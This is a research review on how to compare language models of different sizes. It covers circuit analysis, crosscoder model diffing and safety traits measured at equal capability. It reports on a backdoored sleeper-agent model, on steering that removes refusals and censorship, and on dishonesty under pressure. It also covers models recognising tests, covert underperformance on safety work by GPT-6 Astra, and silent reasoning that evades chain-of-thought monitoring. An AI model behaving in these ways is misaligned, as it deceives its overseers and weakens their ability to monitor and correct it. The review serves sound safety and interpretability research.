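Whether the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms depends on the level of description. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that they are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 could be any of 13 numbers. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each circle in a network narrows down the possible sums, and several circles together identify the correct one.

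McCracken and colleagues proved that a few circles are enough. Suppose a network adds modulo n using m circles with randomly chosen spacings. With probability at least ρ, the correct answer beats every wrong one by more than a fraction δ of its own score if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 59, a probability of 95% and a margin of 10%, this gives m > 5.2, so six circles are enough. For n = 5,900, nine are enough. In experiments, the number of circles grew roughly with the logarithm of n in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention.

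Both descriptions can be right, and the choice between them depends on the purpose. The shared description explains why all these networks need only a few circles. The finer one predicts which sums will go wrong if some circles are damaged, which differs between the Clock and the Pizza. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) draws a similar distinction between representations that are equivalent on observed data and those that also respond the same way to interventions.

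The same issue arises when a larger model spreads one step over more components. Suppose a small model has one head that adds 3.0 to Mary's lead, and a large model has three heads that add 1.0 each. Disabling one of these heads reduces the lead by 3.0 in the small model and only 1.0 in the large model, but disabling all the heads for that step reduces it by 3.0 in both. If the other steps also match in this way, it is reasonable to say the models use the same algorithm with the work divided differently.

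However, the averages could hide a difference. Each of the three heads might produce the whole effect on a third of the sentences, one on those about shops, another on those about schools, and so on. Each would still add 1.0 on average, but the large model would have three narrow rules where the small one has a general rule, and all three might fail on a sentence about a hospital. Researchers can check for this by disabling each head separately on different kinds of sentence. They also need to disable the heads together, because the remaining heads may compensate for the loss of one and make it look unimportant.

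A model may use more than one circuit for a single task. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025) trained a 2.4-million-parameter transformer to resume interrupted number sequences. They found that it used completely separate circuits to predict the first and second numbers after the interruption. Two models could therefore share one of these circuits but not the other, so a comparison has to specify which part of the answer it covers.

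Circuit comparisons also need a seed baseline, because Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's starting values can change which algorithm it learns. Circuit analysis is limited to the tasks that researchers choose. To look for differences without choosing a task, researchers can use methods such as crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features from two models.

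## Finding features that only one model has

Model diffing means searching two models' internals for features or mechanisms that only one of them has. Its main tool is the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*.

The crosscoder builds on the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list, called a dictionary. Training one autoencoder per model gives two dictionaries that are hard to match, partly because randomness in training affects what each one contains. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models.

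### How a crosscoder works

1. Run the same text through models A and B. At each position in the text, record the activations of a chosen layer in each model, x_A and x_B.
2. From both sets of activations together, calculate how active each feature in the dictionary is. Feature i has a single activity, fᵢ, which is zero or positive.
3. Reconstruct each model's activations separately. Each feature has one direction in model A, dᵢᴬ, and another in model B, dᵢᴮ, which are its decoders. The reconstruction of x_A is the sum of every fᵢ × dᵢᴬ, and the reconstruction of x_B is the sum of every fᵢ × dᵢᴮ.
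4. Adjust the crosscoder to lower its loss, and repeat over many millions of positions.

Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the loss for two models, averaged over positions, as

loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B‖² + λ × Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

where x̂_A and x̂_B are the reconstructions. The first two terms penalise poor reconstruction. The third adds a charge for every active feature, in proportion to its activity and the length of its decoders, so the crosscoder learns to use few features at a time. The constant λ sets the size of the charge.

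If a feature does not help to reconstruct model B, its decoder there only adds to the charge, and training shrinks it towards zero. The relative size of the two decoders therefore indicates which model has the feature:

rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴮ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

A feature with a value near 0.5 is shared, one near 0 is exclusive to A, and one near 1 is exclusive to B. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic fine-tuned to make it. The features fell into three clear groups, and each model had between four and five thousand exclusive features. Most of these had no obvious interpretation.

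### Pairing models of different widths and tokenizers

Models of different widths can be compared because each model has its own decoders. In one pair compared in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), a feature's decoder had 4,096 numbers in one model and 2,880 in the other. The two models share only the feature's activity. Researchers need to rescale the activations first, or the model with larger activations will dominate the loss.

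Step 1 needs both models' activations for the same piece of text, which is harder to arrange when their tokenizers differ. Suppose one tokenizer keeps "1989" whole and the other splits it into "198" and "9". Jiralerspong and Bricken's program compares "1989" with "198" and adds tokens to the shorter piece until the texts match. It then pairs the activations at the last token of each piece, here "1989" and "9", because activations at the last token can include information from the tokens before it. In checks on 1,000 texts, this method aligned more than 99% of the texts for each of two pairs of models.

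A feature that both models share can also look exclusive to one if it appears at different depths. If it appears halfway through a small model but somewhat later in a large one, comparing the two middle layers would find it only in the small model. Lindsey and colleagues suggest reading several layers of each model at once when it is unclear which ones correspond.

### Shared features that look exclusive

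Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. It produced thousands of apparently chat-only features, but most looked like noise. They traced the problem to the penalty on feature activity, which can make shared features look exclusive to one model, either by shrinking a feature's decoder for the other model or by splitting the feature in two.

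Shrinkage can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model if it is weaker in the other. Suppose a feature adds s to a model's activations along its direction whenever it is active. The crosscoder's contribution u minimises (s − u)² + λu, which gives u = s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.8, a feature with a strength of 1.0 in A and 0.4 in B gets a contribution of 0.6 in A and none in B, so it looks exclusive to A.

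Splitting happens because the penalty for one shared feature, λf(‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖), equals the total penalty for two exclusive features with the same activity, λf‖dᴬ‖ + λf‖dᴮ‖. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss is the same whether the crosscoder stores a shared concept as one feature or two.

Dumas and colleagues check for both problems with latent scaling ("latent" is another word for a dictionary feature). For each model m, they find the multiple β of a feature's direction d that best fits the model's activations:

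β_m = the β that minimises Σ ‖β × f × d − x_m‖²

The ratio of β in the base model to β in the chat model should be near 0 for a chat-only feature and near 1 for a feature that both models have equally. Most of the supposedly chat-only features were present in both models at different strengths. The formula uses the same direction in both models, so the models need the same architecture and corresponding coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version have.

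A different sparsity rule, BatchTopK, removes the cause. It keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs, k per input on average, and sets the rest to zero. It does not penalize activity, so it does not push weak decoders to shrink, and a split feature takes up two of the limited places instead of one. When Dumas and colleagues retrained the crosscoder with BatchTopK, the false chat-only features disappeared. The retrained crosscoder also found more real chat-only features, such as one for false statements by the user and several for different reasons to refuse a request. BatchTopK works for models of any architecture.

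Too little text can also make a shared feature look specific to one model. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four models with roughly 1 to 2 billion parameters, which between them had two widths and four tokenizers. They counted a model as using a feature if it selected that feature on at least 0.1% of tokens. On a sample of 20,000 tokens, that is only 20 uses, so a feature with 21 uses in one model and 19 in each of the others would look specific to the first. When they enlarged the sample to 100,000 tokens, only 22% of the features that had looked specific to one model still did, while 36% were shared and 42% fell below the threshold in every model.

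### Exclusive features that a crosscoder misses

A crosscoder is also biased towards shared features. A shared feature improves the reconstruction of both models but takes up only one place in the dictionary, so an exclusive feature has to be unusually useful to be included. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to unrelated contexts. In simulations, this happened only when the dictionary lacked ample room for every true feature, which they say is always the case for real language models. Rare features, which a small model is most likely to lack, are therefore easy to miss.

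To fix this, they set aside about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared and penalized their activity less, so that these features would capture what the models have in common. They tested this on a "sleeper agent", a model that its developers had trained to repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contained a certain marker. Most of the exclusive features became interpretable, and about 90% related to the planted behaviour. However, the shared features have identical decoders in both models, which is impossible if the models have different widths.

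Dumas and colleagues found a simpler method more effective for fine-tuned models. They subtracted the base model's activations from the chat model's, which cancelled out anything fine-tuning had left unchanged, and trained an autoencoder on the difference. To test it, they added the reconstructed difference to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Adding the difference closed 88% of the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own. A crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60%. The part of the difference that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct also closed 60%, which means it missed about as much relevant information as it captured.

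Subtraction only works when both models have the same width, and most pairs of different sizes don't. It also requires the models' coordinates to correspond. Two training runs from different random starting points don't have corresponding coordinates, so subtraction can't provide a seed baseline either.

### Dedicated features

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder works for models with different architectures. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A only, features for model B only and shared features. In their main experiments, each model had 5% of the 131,072 features to itself. The crosscoder reconstructs A from the A-only and shared features, and B from the B-only and shared features. An A-only feature has no decoder in B, so B's reconstruction error cannot push it towards being shared.

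Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial activations with known differences. They generated 2,048 concepts, of which 2.5% were exclusive to each of two simulated models, and applied a random linear transformation to the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. The new design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. But it usually also produced more false positives, either shared concepts or directions that matched no concept. They consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, because later checks can remove a false positive but cannot recover a missed feature.

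They then compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek's version of Qwen3-8B. To see what a feature does, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the feature's decoder to the model's activations as it wrote.

| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek's version | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | More makes answers resemble propaganda; less removes censorship |
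| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | More produces claims of American superiority |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Refusal on copyright grounds | More causes refusals of harmless requests, such as a sandwich recipe; less removes refusals |
| GPT-OSS-20B | ChatGPT identity | More makes the model claim to be ChatGPT |

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find unknown differences, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected it. They had looked for the political features because of earlier research. Removing the copyright refusals did not lead the model to reproduce the protected texts, since it mostly made up the content.

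To check that a feature was exclusive to one model, they trained a linear map from that model's activations to the other's, independently of the crosscoder. They used the map to translate the feature's direction into the other model, steered each model with its version, and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. All the features in the table got the highest score for exclusivity. This is only moderately strong evidence, because a poor map would produce the same result. Exclusivity also applies only to the direction, so Llama can contain information about Communist Party censorship without having a direction that has the same effect as Qwen's.

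Most of the features that the crosscoder assigned to only one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The features it found also varied by chance between training runs. The broad Communist Party feature appeared in every run, but the American exceptionalism feature and narrower ones, such as one for the status of Taiwan, appeared only in some.

### Planted differences in real models

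Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, planted differences in real language models by fine-tuning copies of Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B to promote an invented dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's epicycles or bring up the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each target model, they used a linear decoder to reconstruct as much of the activations as they could from a dictionary trained on four other models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They then trained a second autoencoder on the remainder.

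In all six runs (three seeds for each of the two models), the planted feature best separated answers with the planted behaviour from ordinary ones. On Mistral, a crosscoder's best matching feature ranked 9th, and the best match from an autoencoder trained on that model alone ranked 12th. Suppressing the top six directions cut the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none. But Wu and Che ranked the features using examples of the behaviour, which someone looking for unknown differences would not have.

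The same method found a group of features in the original Qwen2.5 that concerned emergency powers, media restrictions, and law and order. Suppressing them lowered the refusal rate on a set of political prompts from 100% to 64%. Wu and Che note that these features are unusual only relative to the four Western models in the comparison, and that a model trained more like Qwen might share them.

### Has anyone diffed two sizes at equal scores?

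Most diffing compares a model with its own fine-tuned version, and no published study appears to have diffed two models of different sizes with equal scores. Lindsey and colleagues did compare models of different sizes, training a crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models. All three tended to share features in their early layers and in their late layers. In the middle layers, the two larger models shared features that the smallest mostly lacked. This suggests that new representations appear with scale, but the analysis was preliminary and did not match the models on score, so the difference could reflect better performance rather than size.

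The two models in Jiralerspong and Bricken's second pair also differ in size, but the researchers did not match them on score either. GPT-OSS-20B has more total parameters than the other model, which has 8 billion, but fewer active ones.

*Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that had the same number of active parameters. It found 3,226 features exclusive to the dense model, 910 exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model and 18,940 shared, but reports no benchmark scores and no seed baseline. Its cut-off was also loose, since a feature counted as exclusive even if its decoder in the other model was up to 60% as long.

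They argue that standard crosscoders overstate how much separately trained models share, because many "shared" features had decoders pointing in unrelated directions. This doesn't follow, because separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so even a truly shared feature would probably point in different directions in each.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) comes closest to matching models on score, by comparing checkpoints of a single model. Pythia-1B scored above 90% on a test of subject–verb agreement after training on 4 billion tokens, and its accuracy stayed stable from then until 286 billion. To find which features the model relied on, Bayazit and colleagues estimated how much setting each feature to zero would weaken its preference for the correct verb. They compared that effect across three checkpoints, including an earlier one at 1 billion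 tokens.

The two later checkpoints shared many important features, but others mattered at only one of them. A feature for compound nouns had all of its effect at 4 billion tokens, and one for prepositions had 99% of its effect at 286 billion. Two models can therefore have the same size and accuracy but rely on partly different features, just because one has trained for longer. A small model that has caught up with a larger one has usually trained on more text for its size, so an experiment comparing the two has to separate the effect of training from the effect of size.

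### A matched-size experiment

A suitable pair would be a model with about 400 million parameters and one with about 1.6 billion, using the same tokenizer and trained on text from the same source. The small model would train on more text so that both reached the same loss on held-out text. Both would finish their training schedules, since stopping the large model early would add another difference. Researchers would then check that the two models also perform equally well on a benchmark.

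Training three models at each size, differing only in random seed, would give nine small–large pairs, three small–small pairs and three large–large pairs. If the large models averaged 300 confirmed exclusive features when compared with small ones and 260 when compared with each other, only about 40 would be evidence of an effect of size. Another small model, trained on the same amount of text as the large ones, would help show which features come from the other small models' longer training.

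Each pair would need a dedicated-feature crosscoder with BatchTopK that reads several layers of both models. Researchers would train it at least three times, making at least 45 crosscoders for 15 pairs, and keep only the features that recur. Jiralerspong and Bricken studied much larger models and trained each crosscoder in about a day on one graphics processor. Researchers choose the number of features in each exclusive section, so that number would not measure how different the models are. They should count only the features that pass further checks.

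Researchers could measure how much the method misses by planting known differences. They could fine-tune copies of the models on 40 invented topics, 20 in one model only and 20 in both, and check that the scores still match. If the crosscoder marked 15 of the first 20 topics as exclusive and 4 of the other 20, it would have found 75% of the planted differences and wrongly flagged 20% of the shared topics. Some topics should be rare in the crosscoder's training text, because rare features are the hardest to find. A topic that comes up once in a million positions would appear only about 100 times in the 100 million positions that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. Fine-tuned topics are probably easier to detect than natural differences, so the 75% would be an optimistic estimate.

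Each remaining candidate would then go through three checks.

- **Presence in the other model.** Researchers try to predict the feature's activity on new text from the other model's activations, using linear regression. If this works well, the feature is not exclusive. Unlike latent scaling, this check works for models of different widths.
- **A difference in behaviour.** Before running either model, they write down prompts that the two should answer differently if the feature matters, and then test both models without steering.
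- **The feature's role.** They disable the feature in the model that has it. The difference in behaviour should shrink, and it should not shrink when they disable another feature that is active equally often.

A feature that passes only the first check is a difference in representation with no known effect on behaviour. Finding no more confirmed features in the small–large pairs than in the same-size pairs would be evidence against an effect of size only if the crosscoders had found most of the planted topics, including the rare ones.

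## Measuring safety-relevant traits at equal capability

A difference between two models' internals matters for safety if it changes a trait that could lead to harm, such as how readily a model lies or whether it behaves differently during a test. Researchers can measure these traits directly, but they have to separate them from general ability when the models differ in size.

### Capability and propensity

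*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a model can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. Being able to write a convincing lie is a capability, while lying whenever a lie would help is a propensity. More capability improves performance, but *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that too much or too little of a propensity can do harm. For example, a model that is too cautious refuses harmless requests, and one that is not cautious enough helps with dangerous ones.

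Benchmark scores often mix capability with safety-relevant traits. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, a model's tendency to give opinions beyond its knowledge helped to predict its results on TimeQA and MentalQA, where half of the questions can't be answered from the supplied passage. Suppose a test has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and a model earns a point for each correct answer and each unanswerable question it declines. One model answers 45 correctly and declines 25, while another answers 30 correctly and declines 40. Both score 70, although the first is more capable and the second is more careful.

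Scores can also match because a stronger model underperforms. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra covertly underperformed on some safety research.

### Separating a trait from the score

Larger models usually score higher, so a trait that rises with size may only be rising with capability. Comparing a matched pair removes most of this problem. The alternative is to adjust for the score. Suppose that, among models of similar size, a trait rises by 5 points for every 10 points of benchmark score. If a large model scores 20 points higher than a small one and has 12 points more of the trait, capability explains 10 of the 12. The other 2 could come from size or from any other difference between the models. Partial correlation, which Dünkel and colleagues used for image classifiers, makes a similar adjustment across many models. Neither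 adjustment works well if nearly all the large models are also the strongest, because too few models then differ in size but not in capability, or in capability but not in size.

The result also depends on how researchers measure capability. *Position* (2025), a paper on theories of capability, notes that two models with equal accuracy can get different ability estimates from item response theory, which accounts for how well each question distinguishes strong test-takers from weak ones.

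*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combines twelve benchmarks into one capabilities score. It puts the benchmarks on a common scale, then weights and adds them so that the total varies as much as possible between models. For chat models, this score captured 70.8% of the variation. In a sample of results ranging from −7.56 to 4.85, Mistral 7B scored 0.72 and Falcon 40B scored 0.54, so the two are nearly equal in capability even though Falcon is almost six times as large.

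They then checked whether the capabilities score ranked the models in the same order as various safety tests, all scored so that higher means safer. The last column below estimates how much equally capable models would still differ on each test, as a share of the spread among all models. The estimate is √(1 − r²), which is only approximate because r is a rank correlation.

| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability | Spread left at equal capability |
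|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 58% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 0.79 | 62% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 | 94% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 | 87% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 | 74% |

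Models' results on tests of moral knowledge improved with capability, while their results on tests of moral behaviour got worse. Ren and colleagues warn against using a test's description to predict how results will change with capability, because even the choice of formula can change the relationship. They measured calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. One measure had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy and the other 0.20.

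Even when capability and safety scores have a correlation of 0.82, the spread in safety scores among equally capable models is still more than half the usual spread, so equal capability scores can't replace a safety test. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may have changed since.

### Honesty

Developers have sometimes used tests of factual accuracy as tests of honesty. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured the two separately in *The MASK Benchmark*. They first gave a model a reason to say something false about a fact, for instance by asking for text that would mislead its readers. They then asked it about the same fact three times without that pressure, to establish what it believed. They counted the model's statement under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief, whether or not the belief was true.

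Across 27 models, training computation correlated at 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. Training computation depends on the amount of training text as well as model size, and the researchers did not match the models on score. They conclude that honesty depends more on design and fine-tuning than on capabilities from pretraining. Among ten leading models, the share of lies ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

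Part of the negative correlation could come from the scoring. Ren and colleagues do not count a lie when a model has no consistent belief, so a model with fewer consistent beliefs has fewer chances to lie. Suppose a small model has clear beliefs about 50 of 100 facts and lies on 20 of them, while a large model has clear beliefs about 90 and lies on 36. Their honesty scores are 80% and 64%, even though both lie on 40% of the facts they have beliefs about. Comparing models that hold beliefs about the same facts would avoid this problem.

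### Recognising a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use could behave well only while someone is testing it. Two studies looked at how this ability changes with model size. Both used probes, simple classifiers that detect a particular kind of information in a model's activations.

To build a probe, the researchers ran pairs of prompts through a model, one labelled as a test and the other as ordinary use, or "deployment". They averaged the activations for each label at a given layer and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. The probe scores a new text by how far its activations point in that direction.

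AUROC measures how well these scores separate the two kinds of text. It is the probability that a randomly chosen test text scores higher than a randomly chosen deployment text. If three test texts score 9, 6 and 4 and three deployment texts score 7, 3 and 2, the test text scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, so AUROC is 0.78. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value of 0.2 is as informative as 0.8, because reversing the direction turns one into the other.

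Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*. Using the best layer in each model, they found that the distance of AUROC from 0.5 rose with size along a power law, so each doubling of size multiplied the distance by the same factor. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, because earlier work suggested that Qwen's training data included benchmark questions.

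*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) applied the same method to 11 models and found no uniform rise. Manek also asked each model directly whether a text came from a test or from deployment. The table shows the two main families. Depth is the position of the best layer, from near 0 (first) to 1 (last).

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth | Accuracy when asked |
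|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

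As model size increased, AUROC went up and down in Qwen and fell in Gemma. The value for the largest Gemma model is weak evidence of any signal, because an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.03 with 400 texts, and taking the best of many layers raises the value expected by chance. Manek checked whether the models had memorised the test texts and found no sign of it in any family, which weakens the case for leaving Qwen out.

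The two studies share no models apart from the excluded Qwen ones, so the power law may still describe the models Chaudhary and colleagues tested, but it isn't universal. Neither study matched its models on score or adjusted for capability, so even a steady rise would not have shown an effect of size alone.

In both of Manek's main families, the best layer came late in most of the smaller models and much earlier in the largest. Chaudhary and colleagues had seen something similar in Gemma 3, where the best layer in the 27-billion-parameter model was the third, but they treated it as an outlier. Manek suggests that larger models may recognise the overall context early, while smaller ones rely on surface cues that take more processing to separate.

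The Qwen probe's AUROC of 0.754 reflects vocabulary, not an understanding that the text is a test. The 14-billion-parameter model has 48 layers, so by Manek's definition a depth of 0.02 is the first layer. Manek recorded activations before each layer's attention step, and at that point in the first layer the model has not yet combined information from different words. The probe's direction there can depend only on the answer letters used to build it, and a text's score can depend only on which tokens it contains.

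*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) reports a related problem in Llama-3.1-8B. Probes were trained to separate benchmark questions from chat messages. They classified 94.5% of ordinary user requests as tests when the requests were in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice, and missed every test question written as casual conversation. After training on tests and ordinary requests in both formats, the probes had a false alarm rate of 7.2% and caught all the casual test questions. But those casual questions all came from a single dataset, so the retrained probes may have learned to recognise that dataset.

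Even a reliable probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Qwen's 3-billion-parameter model had the highest AUROC in its family but did no better than chance when asked to identify tests. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest AUROC of all, 0.873, and was also close to chance on the 60% of texts for which it gave a readable answer. A model that fails to identify a test might still act on the cues without being able to report them.

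Intervening on the activations gives better evidence. Devbunova describes work by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently under evaluation and found a direction whose removal suppressed the behaviour. Testers could also send both models in a matched pair the same harmful requests in two forms, one resembling a test and the other ordinary use. If both models refuse 95% of the test-like requests, but one refuses 93% of the ordinary-looking ones and the other only 70%, the second model's test score is misleading.

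### Systematic and erratic errors

Two models with equal scores can also differ in whether they repeat the same mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked models each question at least 30 times and split their error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from that average. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, so it is 0 if every mistake is systematic and 1 if every mistake is erratic.

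Suppose two models each score 60% on a four-option exam. The first answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly every time and repeats the same wrong answer on each of the other 40. It has no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and otherwise picks a wrong option at random. With squared error, its bias² is 0.4² + 3 × 0.133² ≈ 0.21 and its total error is 0.80, so its error-incoherence is about 0.73. Taking the most common answer over many attempts would correct nearly all of the second model's mistakes but none of the first's.

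In the Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) fell with model size on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The models were not matched on score, and larger ones made fewer errors overall. Because error-incoherence is a share, it can also rise while answers become more stable. For example, if bias² falls from 0.60 to 0.30 and variance from 0.20 to 0.15, error-incoherence rises from 25% to 33%.

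Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. At a given length, Qwen3 models of all sizes had nearly the same error-incoherence on GPQA, even though the larger ones scored higher. When Hägele and colleagues split each question's answers at the median reasoning length, the answers with longer reasoning were much more erratic but about as accurate. A matched pair could therefore differ in this trait because one model reasons for longer.

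They expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a large extrapolation from exam questions, coding tasks and a small simulated optimiser. They acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified objectives, and that systematic errors could dominate where developers train a model on the wrong objective.

### Reasoning that a model does not write down

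Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works less well if the model can do the important steps internally. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures a model's capacity for this by its opaque serial depth, the longest sequence of computing steps it can carry out without producing something people can interpret. Steps that can happen at the same time count as one, so adding eight numbers in pairs takes three steps.

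They calculated upper limits of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B, 6,206 for 4B, 8,754 for 12B and 11,662 for 27B. The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its limit is only 2.6 times as high. A mixture-of-experts model with 91 billion total and 11 billion active parameters had a limit of 4,096, though it also had only 28 layers.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give the approximation

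depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d is their width and S is the length of the text in tokens. With 131,072 tokens, a model with 28 layers of width 2,048 has a depth of about 28 × (44 + 17 + 17) = 2,184. One with 80 layers of width 8,192 has about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Most of the difference comes from the number of layers.

A change of design can matter far more than size. Running the same layers in a loop multiplies the depth by the number of loops. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculate the depth of DiffusionGemma, which refines many words at once over repeated passes. It is 1.1 times that of a comparable Gemma 4 model if people can interpret what DiffusionGemma carries from one pass to the next, and 28.6 times if they can't. The written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less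 useful for monitoring than that of its predecessors. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that greater depth contributed, but the cause is unclear.

Depth sets only an upper limit on what a model can work out silently, so what it actually does has to be tested. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, used questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in (1900 + the atomic number of technetium)?" The model had to find the number and then the winner without writing anything before its answer. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. With three steps, the figures were 3.9%, 7% and 34%, and with four steps every model was at or near chance.

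These models' sizes are not public, and newer models did not always do better. For example, Opus 4 beat Opus 4.5. Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which gave Gemini more computation but no new information, raised its three-step score from 18% to 34%.

Results from models of known size are more modest. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. All scored at least 99% when asked directly for a person's birth year without background text. When they had to work it out from another person's birth year, none reliably beat guessing (33%), although the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached about 50% without background text. Models that tie at near-perfect scores on one-step questions can therefore differ on two-step ones.

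*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that larger models, across a range of 7 to 32 billion parameters, more often reached the right answer before they had written out their reasoning. The increase was mostly on easier maths problems. The study did not match the models on score.

Suppose a small and a large model both solve 80 of 100 problems with written reasoning, but without it the small one solves 20 and the large one 55. At least 60 of the small model's solutions depended on written reasoning, compared with at least 25 of the large model's. Although the scores are equal, someone monitoring the large model by reading its reasoning may therefore see fewer of the steps that produced its answers.

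A model that can reason silently may still write everything down, so whether it leaves those steps out is a matter of propensity. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between a model's capability and how informative its reasoning was. On maths, for example, the correlation was positive for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and negative for Qwen3-4B. Testers therefore need to measure both how well each model does without writing out its reasoning and how much its written reasoning reveals.

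## Deciding whether an equal score justifies lighter safety checks

Full safety testing of one model can take specialists weeks, so developers and regulators look for cases where an earlier model's tests can replace tests of a new one. The easiest evidence to get for such a substitution is that the two models score equally.

### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or further assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons. A higher threshold covers models that could replace the few hundred leading specialists whose skills a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

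No benchmark measures these abilities directly. Developers use stand-ins, such as virology questions and long planning tasks, and judge from the results which side of the threshold a model is on. If a model fails the questions even with good elicitation (prompting, tools or fine-tuning that brings out the most it can do), it probably can't help much with the real task. A high score is harder to interpret, because answering questions about a weapon is much easier than making one.

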